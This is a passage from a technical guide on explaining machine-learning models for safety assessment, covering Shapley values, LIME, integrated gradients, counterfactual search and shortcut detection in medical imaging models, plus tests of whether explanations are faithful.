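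The conditional approach avoids these artificial applicants but can give credit to features that the model never uses. In Merrick and Taly's example, a removals company's model recommends every man and no woman. Men make up 90% of the applicants in the company's data and all of the good lifters. For a man who is a good lifter, the conditional approach gives 0.05 to sex and 0.05 to lifting ability, because knowing that someone is a good lifter is enough to predict that the model will recommend him. The interventional approach correctly gives 0.10 to sex and nothing to lifting ability. A regulator who saw only the conditional result would think that the model relied equally on sex and lifting ability.

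Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features, where the conditional approach gave credit to the other seven. They also showed that when every value in the data is unique, as is common with precise measurements, all the features receive equal credit, whatever the model does. This happens because only the applicant's own record matches on any feature. Engineers can accept near matches instead, but the result then depends on how close they require a match to be.

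Researchers disagree about which approach is right. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that removing a feature means breaking its link with the other features, so the interventional approach is correct and the theory behind SHAP was mistaken. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite view for risk management, because the interventional approach can give implausibly large credit to highly correlated features.

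*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) tested both approaches on a loan-default model. The researchers ranked each applicant's features with each approach, then set the top ones to their average values. Using the interventional ranking lowered predicted risk far more. This is a fair test of what the model uses, but it favours the interventional approach because, like that approach, it changes features without regard to the others. It doesn't show that a real applicant could change those features one at a time, or that doing so would reduce the real risk of default.

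The interventional approach is usually the better starting point for design-time explanation, because the assessor wants to know what the model uses. The conditional approach is better for learning which measurements carry information about an outcome, such as which genes are associated with a disease. If two features are strongly correlated, engineers can switch them together as a single feature. In the credit example, the pair would then receive all 60 points against the reference, and neither problem would arise. The explanation would no longer divide the points between *A* and *B*, but the data could not support that division.

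Engineers who know how one feature influences another can use the method in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), which also credits a feature for its indirect effects, such as income's effect on the score through savings. The team has to supply a diagram of these causal links, and an assessor would need to review it along with the attribution.

### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple model to the opaque model's outputs near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any model that engineers can query. The engineer first divides the input into parts that a person can understand and the software can switch off, such as words in a text or patches of an image. LIME then works in four steps:

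1. It creates many altered copies of the input by switching off random parts.
2. It runs the opaque model on every copy.
3. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. It fits a linear model with at most *K* parts to the weighted outputs.

The linear model *g* minimises

Σ exp(−D²/σ²) × [f(*z*) − g(*z*)]²

over the altered copies *z*, where f is the opaque model, D is the distance of a copy from the original, and σ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The explanation is the list of coefficients in *g*. It answers the question of which parts matter most in a straight-line approximation of the model near this input.

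To apply LIME to the credit example, let switching off a part mean giving the applicant savings or removing the missed payment. Suppose that LIME samples the four combinations equally often, and let D² be the number of changes. With σ = 1, the best fit is

g = −6.0 + 41.9*A* + 31.9*B*

The coefficients depend on the kernel width. With a very small σ they approach 50 and 40, the amounts by which the score falls when the engineer removes one problem at a time. With a very large σ they approach 35 and 25, which in this small example equal the Shapley values against the reference with neither problem. The data provide no basis for choosing a width. The fit is also imperfect. At σ = 1 it predicts 67.8 for an applicant whose real score is 70, and −6 for one whose real score is 10.

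Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies of an input to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining each prediction from a large image network took about ten minutes. They acknowledge that if a model curves sharply even close to the input, no linear explanation may be faithful, and they suggest reporting how well the linear model fits. Switching off patches of an image can't explain every behaviour. If a network labels sepia photographs as old, the colour is in every patch, so no particular patch is responsible.

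*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes several sources of uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation. An engineer can check for this uncertainty by rerunning LIME with different random samples and kernel widths. If the main reason given for a prediction changes between runs, a safety case should not depend on a single run.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients suits neural networks with many inputs, such as image models. A gradient measures how much the output changes when one input changes by a tiny amount. A gradient computed only at the actual input can mislead, because the model's output may have leveled off there. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as an input rises from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. The gradient is zero at an input of 2, even though the input accounts for the entire score.

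Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a reference input *x*′ to the actual input *x*:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the way along the line. The attributions add up to f(*x*) − f(*x*′), so each one measures how much its input contributed to the change in the network's output between the reference and this case.

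The credit formula also works for values of *A* and *B* between 0 and 1. Starting from the reference with neither problem, both values are equal to α along the line, so

*A*: ∫₀¹ (20 + 30α) dα = 35

*B*: ∫₀¹ (10 + 30α) dα = 25

These attributions match the Shapley values computed against the same reference, but the two methods can disagree on other models. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two features. With a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first feature, while Shapley values give half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues regard the choice between these answers as somewhat subjective.

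Software approximates the integral with a sum over discrete steps. With 20 steps, the credit example gives 35.75 and 25.75, which add up to 61.5 instead of 60. With 300 steps, the total is 60.1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5%, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. They recommend comparing the total with the actual change in output and adding steps if the gap is too large.

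Integrated gradients needs much less computation than Shapley values for an image. A 100-by-100-pixel image has 10,000 inputs, so switching them one at a time in even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network. But integrated gradients requires access to the network's gradients, which a supplier may not provide, and it does not work on decision trees, whose outputs change in jumps.

Engineers often use a black image as the reference because it contains no objects and produces a score near zero. But a black pixel in the input has *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ = 0, so it receives no attribution, however the network uses it. For the aircraft detector, the dark silhouette of an aircraft against a bright sky might receive almost none. Engineers can repeat the calculation with a white image or random noise as the reference, and should distrust any conclusion that depends on which reference they use.

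Developers should also be careful about claiming that one of these methods is mathematically proven to be the correct one. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original proof that integrated gradients was unique, and it provides four new proofs. Each proof shows that integrated gradients is the only method with certain properties, but an assessor may reasonably want different properties. Sundararajan and Najmi make a similar criticism of Shapley values, since many versions are based on the same theorem but give very different results.

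### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change to the input that produces a desired output. The credit example has only two single changes to try. Giving the applicant savings lowers the score to 20, and removing the missed payment lowers it to 30. Both scores are below 40, so either change alone reverses the refusal.

A counterfactual differs from an attribution, which divides the difference in score between the applicant and a reference among the features. Replacing the reference with the whole population reversed the order of the attributions, but the two counterfactuals would stay the same because they don't involve a population. If the lender instead refused everyone who scores 25 or more, removing the missed payment would no longer be enough to avoid refusal, but the attributions of the score would not change. The two counterfactual changes lower the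 score by 50 and 40 points. Their total of 90 exceeds the 60 points between the applicant and the reference because each change removes the whole interaction.

Larger models have too many possible changes to try them all. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) describes a search for an input *x*′ that minimises

λ[f(*x*′) − *y*′]² + d(*x*, *x*′)

The first part measures how far the model's output is from the target *y*′, and the second measures how far the new input is from the original. The software searches with a small λ, then increases it until the output is close enough to the target. It repeats the search from several random starting points, since each run may find a different solution. The best solution becomes the explanation, and the others can serve as alternatives. The whole process amounts to a few training-style optimisations on a single input, which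 take little compute if the model has gradients.

The distance d decides which changes count as small. The paper suggests

d(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of people's values for feature *k* from the median. If that figure is €2,000 for savings and €500 for monthly income, an extra €3,000 in savings counts as 1.5 and an extra €1,000 a month counts as 2. This distance tends to produce explanations that change only a few features. It fails for features like *A* and *B*, however. If 90% of people have the same value, the median absolute deviation is zero and the formula divides by it, so the team has to choose another scale and justify it.

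The researchers tried several distances on a network that predicted law students' grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. The data recorded race as 0 for white and 1 for Black. With an ordinary squared distance, the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0 for race. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, it returned a grade average of −1.6 for one student. The distance above gave sensible results. For example, the network would predict an average grade for one student if their exam score were 34.0.

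In the final results, the counterfactuals for both Black students among the five examples also changed their race to white. This shows that the network's predictions for them depended on race, which an assessor would want to know. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to change the output.

A counterfactual has to be plausible, meaning that the changed input could exist. For an image network, a search can often find a change too small for a person to see that makes the network give a completely different label. A camera wouldn't produce the changed image, so it reveals a weakness in the network but doesn't show which visible object the network relied on. For tables of data, engineers can limit each feature to its observed range and permitted values. They also have to check combinations of features,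 because a 19-year-old with 15 years in the same job would pass if age and time in the job were checked separately.

If the explanation is meant to help an applicant, the change must also be actionable. The applicant can build up savings but can't undo a missed payment. The second counterfactual is still useful if the payment record is wrong, because it shows that correcting the record would reverse the refusal. The paper therefore recommends offering several counterfactuals. It also acknowledges that its method ignores causal links between features, so a search may return a higher income with no change in job or working hours.

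Assessors can learn from counterfactuals even when an applicant could not act on them. For example, changing only a person's race directly tests whether the model's output depends on race. Engineers should therefore keep two lists of the features that the search may change, one for applicants and one for assessors.

### Recording the settings

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that 26 explanation methods differ in three choices: how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they analyse, and how they summarise each feature's influence. These choices are a good starting point for a record that lets another team reproduce an explanation. The method's name is not enough, because even "TreeSHAP" does not specify how the software filled in the removed features. Sundararajan and Najmi had to ask one of its developers what the original version assumed.

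Teams easily overlook which of a model's outputs they explained. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) raises this problem for models that can report log odds, a probability or a decision. In the credit example, suppose the output is 1 for refusal and 0 for acceptance. Against the reference with neither problem, *A* and *B* each receive 0.5, because the lender refuses only when both are present. When the output was the score, they received 35 and 25.

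Attributions also depend on whether the software averages before or after converting log odds to probabilities. If two reference applicants have default probabilities of 1% and 50%, the average probability is 25.5%, but averaging their log odds and converting the result back gives about 9.1%. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives this as one reason two credit attributions can differ. To attribute refusals, the paper averages log odds and uses a reference that passes the lender's test. A lender that adopts this approach should record both the averaging method and the reference.

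| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model and case | Model version, data preparation, exact input and output |
| Output explained | Score, probability, log odds or decision, and the scale used for averaging |
| Features | Names, units and any features switched together |
| Reference input | Exact values, or the stored reference cases and the rule for selecting them |
| Missing features | Fixed values, interventional draws or conditional draws, and how close a match had to be |
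| Software | Method, version, options and random seed |
| Shapley values | Number of reference cases and orders sampled, uncertainty interval and spread |
| LIME | Parts switched off, number of copies, distance, kernel width, *K* and quality of fit |
| Integrated gradients | Number of steps, and the gap between the total and the change in output |
| Counterfactual search | Target output, distance, permitted values, fixed features, number of starts and all solutions found |

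Before submitting the explanation, the developers can ask a colleague who did not produce it to recompute the figures from this record and the stored files. For the credit example, the colleague should get exactly 3.65 and 34.65, because the calculation covers the whole population and every order. For a sampled attribution, the same random seed should give the same figures, and a different seed should usually give figures within the reported uncertainty. If either check fails, the record is missing a setting or the sample was too small.

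## Finding the wrong reasons a model relies on

Developers can use attributions and counterfactuals to look for shortcuts, which ordinary testing rarely exposes. Researchers also call reliance on a shortcut the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was actually watching its trainer's reactions. A systematic search has six steps:

1. Write down which factors should affect the output and which should not.
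2. Compute attributions for many cases and group the similar ones.
3. Look through the groups for a cue that should not matter.
4. Alter that cue, leave everything else alone, and measure the change in the output.
5. Test the model on data from another source.
6. Repair the data or the model, then repeat the search.

### Deciding in advance what should matter

Suppose a team is building a model to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Before anyone sees an explanation, the developers and a radiologist could agree on a list like this:

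| Factor | Should it affect the score? | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudiness in the lungs | Yes | Add or remove it |
| Letter marking the patient's left or right side | No | Swap it with the letter from another image |
| Height of the shoulders in the picture | No | Move the shoulders up or down |
| Sharpness of the image | No | Blur or resize the image |
| Patient's sex | Only if clinicians can defend it | Compare men and women with similar lungs |

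The list makes it harder to invent a medical reason afterwards for whatever a heat map highlights, but it will never be complete. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) calls it impractical to track every potentially misleading feature in medical data, partly because hospitals record details of their images inconsistently. The second step of the search can uncover cues that nobody listed.

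### Grouping explanations: the watermark case

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design based on statistics of small image patches, and the other was a deep neural network already trained on a much larger collection. Their average precision on horses, which measures how well they ranked pictures with horses above the rest, was almost equal at 80.5% and 81.6%.

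The researchers explained the classifiers with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards from layer to layer until it reaches the pixels. Each unit *j* divides its relevance R among its inputs in proportion to their contributions *z*:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ *z*ᵢⱼ) × Rⱼ

If a unit has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs receive relevances of 6 and 2. The pixel scores add up to the output.

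The heat map of a horse picture highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but a copyright tag in the lower left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the benchmark's horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed in almost a decade of use. When the researchers edited the tag out of a picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse.

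People can't inspect thousands of heat maps by eye, so the researchers developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). It shrinks the heat maps to a common size and applies spectral clustering, which links each map to similar ones and looks for groups with few links between them. The calculation produces a series of numbers called eigenvalues, and a large jump between two of them suggests how many distinct groups there are. A person then examines the groups. SpRAy found four for the horse pictures:

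- a horse and rider
- a tag in an upright picture
- hurdles and other show-jumping scenery
- a tag in a wide picture

SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected heat maps for all 20 categories. The network needed square images, so the software filled out rectangular ones by repeating the pixels at the border. In pictures of aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network used it as evidence of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the output.

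SpRAy found the padding without anyone having to suspect it first. But it compares heat maps by position, which is probably why it put the tag in two groups, so it might miss a cue that appears in a different place in each picture.

### Altering the cue and changing the hospital: the COVID-19 case

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks on similar data. Their 408 positive images came from an online collection taken from scientific publications and websites, and their 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

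The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also performed poorly on the other dataset, even though the Spanish positive and negative cases came from the same region. The researchers checked whether simpler models would transfer better and whether the Spanish positives were harder because some showed no visible disease, but neither explained the gap.

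They then computed saliency maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many reference images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the letters marking left and right, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. Radiologists don't routinely use the edges or the diaphragm to assess COVID-19.

The researchers also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it often added or removed letters and altered the borders too. This technique can reveal differences between two sets of images that nobody thought to look for. A classifier may not use every difference, so each one still needs a direct test.

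For that test, the researchers exchanged the letters between a positive and a negative image. They also moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images. For comparison, they made 1,000 random changes with patches of the same size and calculated

*p* = (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1)

where *n* is the number of random changes and *r* is how many of them had a larger effect than the suspected cue.

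| Edit | Change in log odds of COVID-19 | Effect on the odds | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image receives the letter from a negative one | −5.63 | Divided by about 280 | 0.001 |
| Negative image receives the letter from a positive one | +13.85 | Multiplied by about 1 million | 0.005 |
| Shoulders in a negative image move to the top corners | +6.57 | Multiplied by about 710 | 0.005 |

The effects are very large, but each figure comes from a single image. The figures show that the network can respond to these cues, but not how often the cues decide a diagnosis. A developer preparing evidence for an assessor should repeat the swap on several hundred pairs and report how often the decision changes.

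Testing a model at another hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from either dataset. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both datasets, a network could use sex to improve its score on both. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease.

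### Testing a named concept

A heat map shows where the important pixels are but not what they represent. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures a network's sensitivity to a concept that the engineer chooses. To test for the letters on X-rays, the engineer collects a set of images with the letters and a set of random images. The engineer runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The vector *v*, perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, points towards the side for images with the letters.

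For an image *x* and a class *k*, such as COVID-19, the sensitivity is

S(*x*) = ∇h(a(*x*)) · *v*

Here a(*x*) is the layer's activations, and h is the rest of the network, which turns them into the score for class *k*. If the gradient is (2, −1) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8), S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. A small move towards the concept would raise the COVID-19 score. The TCAV score is the share of images in the class for which this is true:

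TCAV = (number of images in class *k* with S(*x*) > 0) / (number of images in class *k*)

If S is positive for 170 of 200 COVID-19 images, the score is 0.85. Some random directions also produce high scores, so the engineer repeats the calculation with random images in place of the concept set and checks that the concept's scores differ significantly from the random ones.

The score counts only the direction of each effect, not its size, so a trivial effect on every image would score 1. The result also depends on the chosen examples. If every image with letters came from one hospital, the test might measure sensitivity to that hospital's scanner rather than to the letters.

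### Tracing an error to training examples

Influence functions estimate which training examples caused an error. The direct method would be to delete an example, retrain the model and see whether the error shrinks, but with 100,000 images this would take 100,000 rounds of training. Koh and Liang proposed in 2017 that developers estimate the result from the existing model:

change in test loss if example *z* is removed ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇L(*z*test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

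L is the loss, which measures the error on one case, and *n* is the number of training examples. The gradients are with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A negative result means removing the example would reduce the error, so the example was harmful.

Take a model with one parameter that predicts the same hospital stay for everyone. It learned the average of 100 recorded stays, which is 10 days, and one of these records wrongly lists a stay of 30 days. The test patient stayed 9 days. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradients are 10 − 9 = 1 for the test patient and 10 − 30 = −20 for the wrong record, and H is 1. The estimated change is

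(1/100) × 1 × 1 × (−20) = −0.20

Actually deleting the record and recalculating the average changes the loss by −0.18, so the estimate is close. Such estimates are less reliable for deep networks, partly because H would have a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters, so software has to approximate it.

To find a shortcut, an engineer takes a healthy patient whom the model labelled positive, lists the training images that contributed most to the error, and looks for something they share, such as the same style of letter. Jia and colleagues used the method on failed extubations, where the shared feature was already in the records, whereas a person has to notice the shared feature in images.

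### Shortcuts in foundation models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, which converts each image into a list of numbers called a representation. They then train a small classifier on these representations. A shortcut in the foundation model can therefore affect every product built on it.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues tested this on PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images, in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), later published in a journal as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025). They trained a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP's representations. Its accuracy, averaged over positive and negative cases, was 88.6% overall but 75.2% on images from the online collection that had also supplied DeGrave and colleagues' positives. The classifier wrongly labelled 40% of the negative images from that collection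 as positive, or about 10 of only 25 in the test set.

To find the cause, the researchers used BiLRP, which extends LRP to pairs of images and shows which parts make their representations similar. For two COVID-19 images, the similarity came from text written on both. The researchers found this without knowing which collection each image came from or choosing a diagnostic task, so a developer could run the same check before building anything on the model.

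Other foundation models used different shortcuts. CLIP, a general model trained to match images with text, relied partly on a logo to recognise garbage trucks. A classifier built on it identified types of truck with 85.0% accuracy, which fell to 80.5% when the researchers added the logo to every picture. After they removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text, accuracy on the altered pictures rose to 85.0%. Two other models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, responded to the people in fishing photographs instead of the fish. When every picture included people, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and BarlowTwins' fell from 83.1% to 75.6%.

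Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these faults more to how the models learn than to the data. They found a similar fault in a simple detector of manufacturing defects, which compares each product with pictures of sound ones. The detector was sensitive to fine pixel noise. When the researchers switched to a better method of resizing images, which removed the noise, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the input before detection restored its performance. A routine software update that improves a factory's images could cause the same failure.

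Researchers often test whether they can identify the hospital an image came from using a foundation model's representation of it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that identifying the hospital this way does not prove that a diagnostic classifier uses this information. Stronger evidence comes from altering the hospital cue, breaking its link with the diagnosis, or comparing images of the same tissue taken under different conditions.

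The review also describes Zhang's (2026) attempt to remove the hospital signal from UNI, a foundation model for tissue slides. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, close to chance, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The small drop in disease AUC could mean that the classifier had used the hospital as a shortcut, or that the repair removed some useful medical information. The review warns that such repairs can remove both shortcuts and useful information.

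It is still unclear how medical models implement these shortcuts internally. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines a chest X-ray model to find the components responsible, and reports no known earlier work that identified them in a medical model of this type.

### Experiments with planted faults

Explanations helped researchers find shortcuts in the watermark and COVID-19 cases, but these successes don't show how many shortcuts explanations miss. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured this by planting shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. In one experiment, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all children in the pre-puberty class and trained a network to estimate bone age. In others, they added stripes or blurred the background.

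They confirmed that each shortcut had worked by adding the cue to images that the network had placed in other classes. They counted a network as faulty if it then moved more than 85% of these images to the class linked to the cue, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10%, whichever cue was added.

They then compared heat maps with a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. They regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. The ideal map highlights only the tag. SmoothGrad, one of the four methods, averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, and guided backpropagation keeps only the positive signals as it works backwards. The results for the tag on hand X-rays were:

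| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network on tagged images, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty network against sound network, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the faulty network relied on it, but they also highlighted it considerably when the sound network did not. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to run a swap test, not proof of a shortcut. All four methods were poor at revealing the blurred background.

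The last row represents an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and has no tagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this engineer. On their scale, three of the four scores show only weak similarity, so the faulty network's maps did look different from the sound network's. But an engineer normally has no sound copy of the network to compare with, and a map of an untagged image can't point to a tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. Its subtitle suggests that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, but the paper also evaluates explanations by comparing faulty and sound models.

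TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it produced fewer false alarms. It did not detect the blur even when they tested for it, and tests of ordinary medical concepts gave no sign of a problem. Influence functions ranked more of the altered training images near the top for a faulty network, but only if the engineer started from a test image containing the cue.

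The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, people gave faulty models a median rating of 3 if they saw explanations from TCAV, SmoothGrad or influence functions, and 4 if they saw no explanation. With a warning, the median fell to 2 for people using TCAV but stayed at 3 for those using the other two methods. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV clearly rejected the faulty models.

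An earlier study, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2020), had similarly mixed results. The explanations exposed a planted background shortcut but did not conclusively identify mislabelled training examples. Participants failed to identify defective models from attributions and relied mainly on the models' predictions.

SpRAy could reveal the padding, which nobody suspected, because Lapuschkin and colleagues had images that contained it, whereas the unknown-shortcut test in these experiments withheld every image with the cue. Engineers should therefore compute explanations for the training images as well as the test images, because any cue the model learned in training must appear in the training images. This is harder with a foundation model, because the developer may not have its original training data.

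### Claiming that unintended behaviour is absent

A short calculation shows how little a set of unremarkable heat maps contributes to EASA's goal of showing that unintended behaviour is absent. Suppose that a cue appears in a share *q* of images and an engineer reviews *n* heat maps from randomly chosen images. As with a run of failure-free trials, the chance that none of them contains the cue is

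(1 − *q*)ⁿ

The tag appears in a fifth of the horse images (*q* = 0.2), so a reviewer who checks 14 randomly chosen maps has less than a 5% chance of seeing none with the tag. For a cue that appears in one image out of 1,000, the reviewer would have to check about 3,000 maps to bring this chance down to 5%. The reviewer also has to recognise the cue, which is difficult if it is a slight blur.

A developer can support a narrower claim, for instance that swapping the letters marking left and right changes the diagnosis in fewer than 1% of images. The developer can make the same kind of claim for each forbidden factor on the list, using the same arithmetic as for any other pass criterion.

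Some tests can also detect cues that nobody has identified in advance. For the X-ray model, engineers can cover the lungs in every image with a rectangle of fixed size, which hides the evidence the model should use. If the model still separates positive from negative cases, it must be using something outside the rectangle. If it fails, the unfamiliar rectangle may have disrupted it, so the engineers should also train a new model on the covered images. If the new model succeeds, the data contain a usable cue elsewhere in the image, though this could be a genuine sign of illness. Neither test can detect a shortcut inside the lungs, such as sharpness or contrast.

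For those cues, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* trains a separate detector for each type of shortcut and runs it on a dataset. If a detector for sharpness can tell COVID-19 images from the others, sharpness is a possible shortcut. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A clean result rules out only the cues the detectors were built to find. BIMCV, one of the three curated datasets, supplied the positive images in DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish dataset, and networks trained on that dataset still failed elsewhere.

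## Testing whether an explanation is true to the model

A plausible explanation matches what people expect, but it may not be faithful to the model. A radiologist who sees a heat map centred on a cloudy patch of lung will probably find it convincing, even if the network based its diagnosis on a letter in the corner of the X-ray. An implausible map would at least prompt someone to investigate.

People can use an explanation successfully without understanding the model. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 200 people saw explanations of a simulated classifier. Because it was simulated, the researchers knew exactly how correct each explanation was. Some participants predicted the classifier's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it used.

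Developers can't directly measure whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that if people already knew what was important to a model's decisions, they wouldn't need to estimate it. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) adds that the usual definitions of faithfulness have important loopholes. Developers therefore rely on indirect tests, which can show that an explanation is unfaithful but can't prove that it is faithful.

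### Randomising the model

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so an explanation of what it learned should change when the weights do. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing the weights of trained image networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input. After each step they recomputed the heat maps and compared them with the originals.

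The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Grad-CAM uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer to mark broad regions of the image. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed even after the researchers randomised every layer, so the maps could not have depended much on what the network had learned.

After the researchers randomized the weights in several blocks of layers, a person could still make out the bird in the integrated gradients heat map. The ranking of pixels by size of attribution also stayed similar, but when the ranking included each attribution's sign, its correlation with the original fell to about zero almost immediately. A team that displays its maps without signs could easily mistake a heat map from a randomized network for a good explanation.

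The researchers also compared the heat maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. Some of the heat maps looked strikingly similar to that output. Such maps may look reasonable because edges often coincide with the object in a picture.

In a second version of the test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images, which it could do only by memorising them. A faithful explanation of this network should differ from that of a network trained on the true labels. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of the digit. Unlike the first version, this test also works for models without layers, such as boosted trees.

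Passing a randomization-based sanity check is weak evidence that an explanation is true to the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls these checks necessary but not sufficient. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that pure noise passes easily. Two unrelated noise maps have no covariance, so the usual similarity score between them is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result on the test.

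They also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when engineers randomise only the upper layers. The network is g(φ(*x*)), where φ is the intact lower part and g is the upper part. If φ doesn't respond to a patch of grass, the output can't either, whatever weights g has. A faithful method will therefore give the grass no relevance before or after randomisation. In their experiments, guided backpropagation did worse than gradient-based methods on the randomisation test but clearly better on a test that covered parts of the image.

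The result of a randomisation test also depends on the task the networks learned. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) changed that task, and guided backpropagation then passed. Engineers should use randomisation to reject methods that barely respond to the model, but not to rank the others.

### Deleting the top-ranked inputs

If an explanation ranks inputs correctly, deleting the top ones should change the output more than deleting the same number at random. Suppose a detector gives an aircraft a score of 0.95. Deleting the top 5% of pixels lowers the score to 0.30, while deleting a random 5% lowers it to 0.90, so the explanation passes on this image. If both deletions lowered the score to about 0.60, the ranking would be no better than chance.

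A picture with grey holes is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the score may fall simply because the image is strange. Hooker and colleagues measured how large this effect can be, using a network that classified 76.68% of ordinary images correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on images damaged in the same way, and these reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify the images had survived the deletion.

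*Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes earlier work in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the value used to replace deleted pixels.

Hooker and colleagues proposed to solve the problem with a test called remove and retrain (ROAR). The engineer deletes the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. They checked the idea on artificial data in which only four of the 16 inputs carried information about the answer. Without retraining, accuracy fell fairly quickly even when they deleted inputs in the worst possible order, with the four informative ones last. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until they had deleted 75% of the inputs and started on the informative ones.

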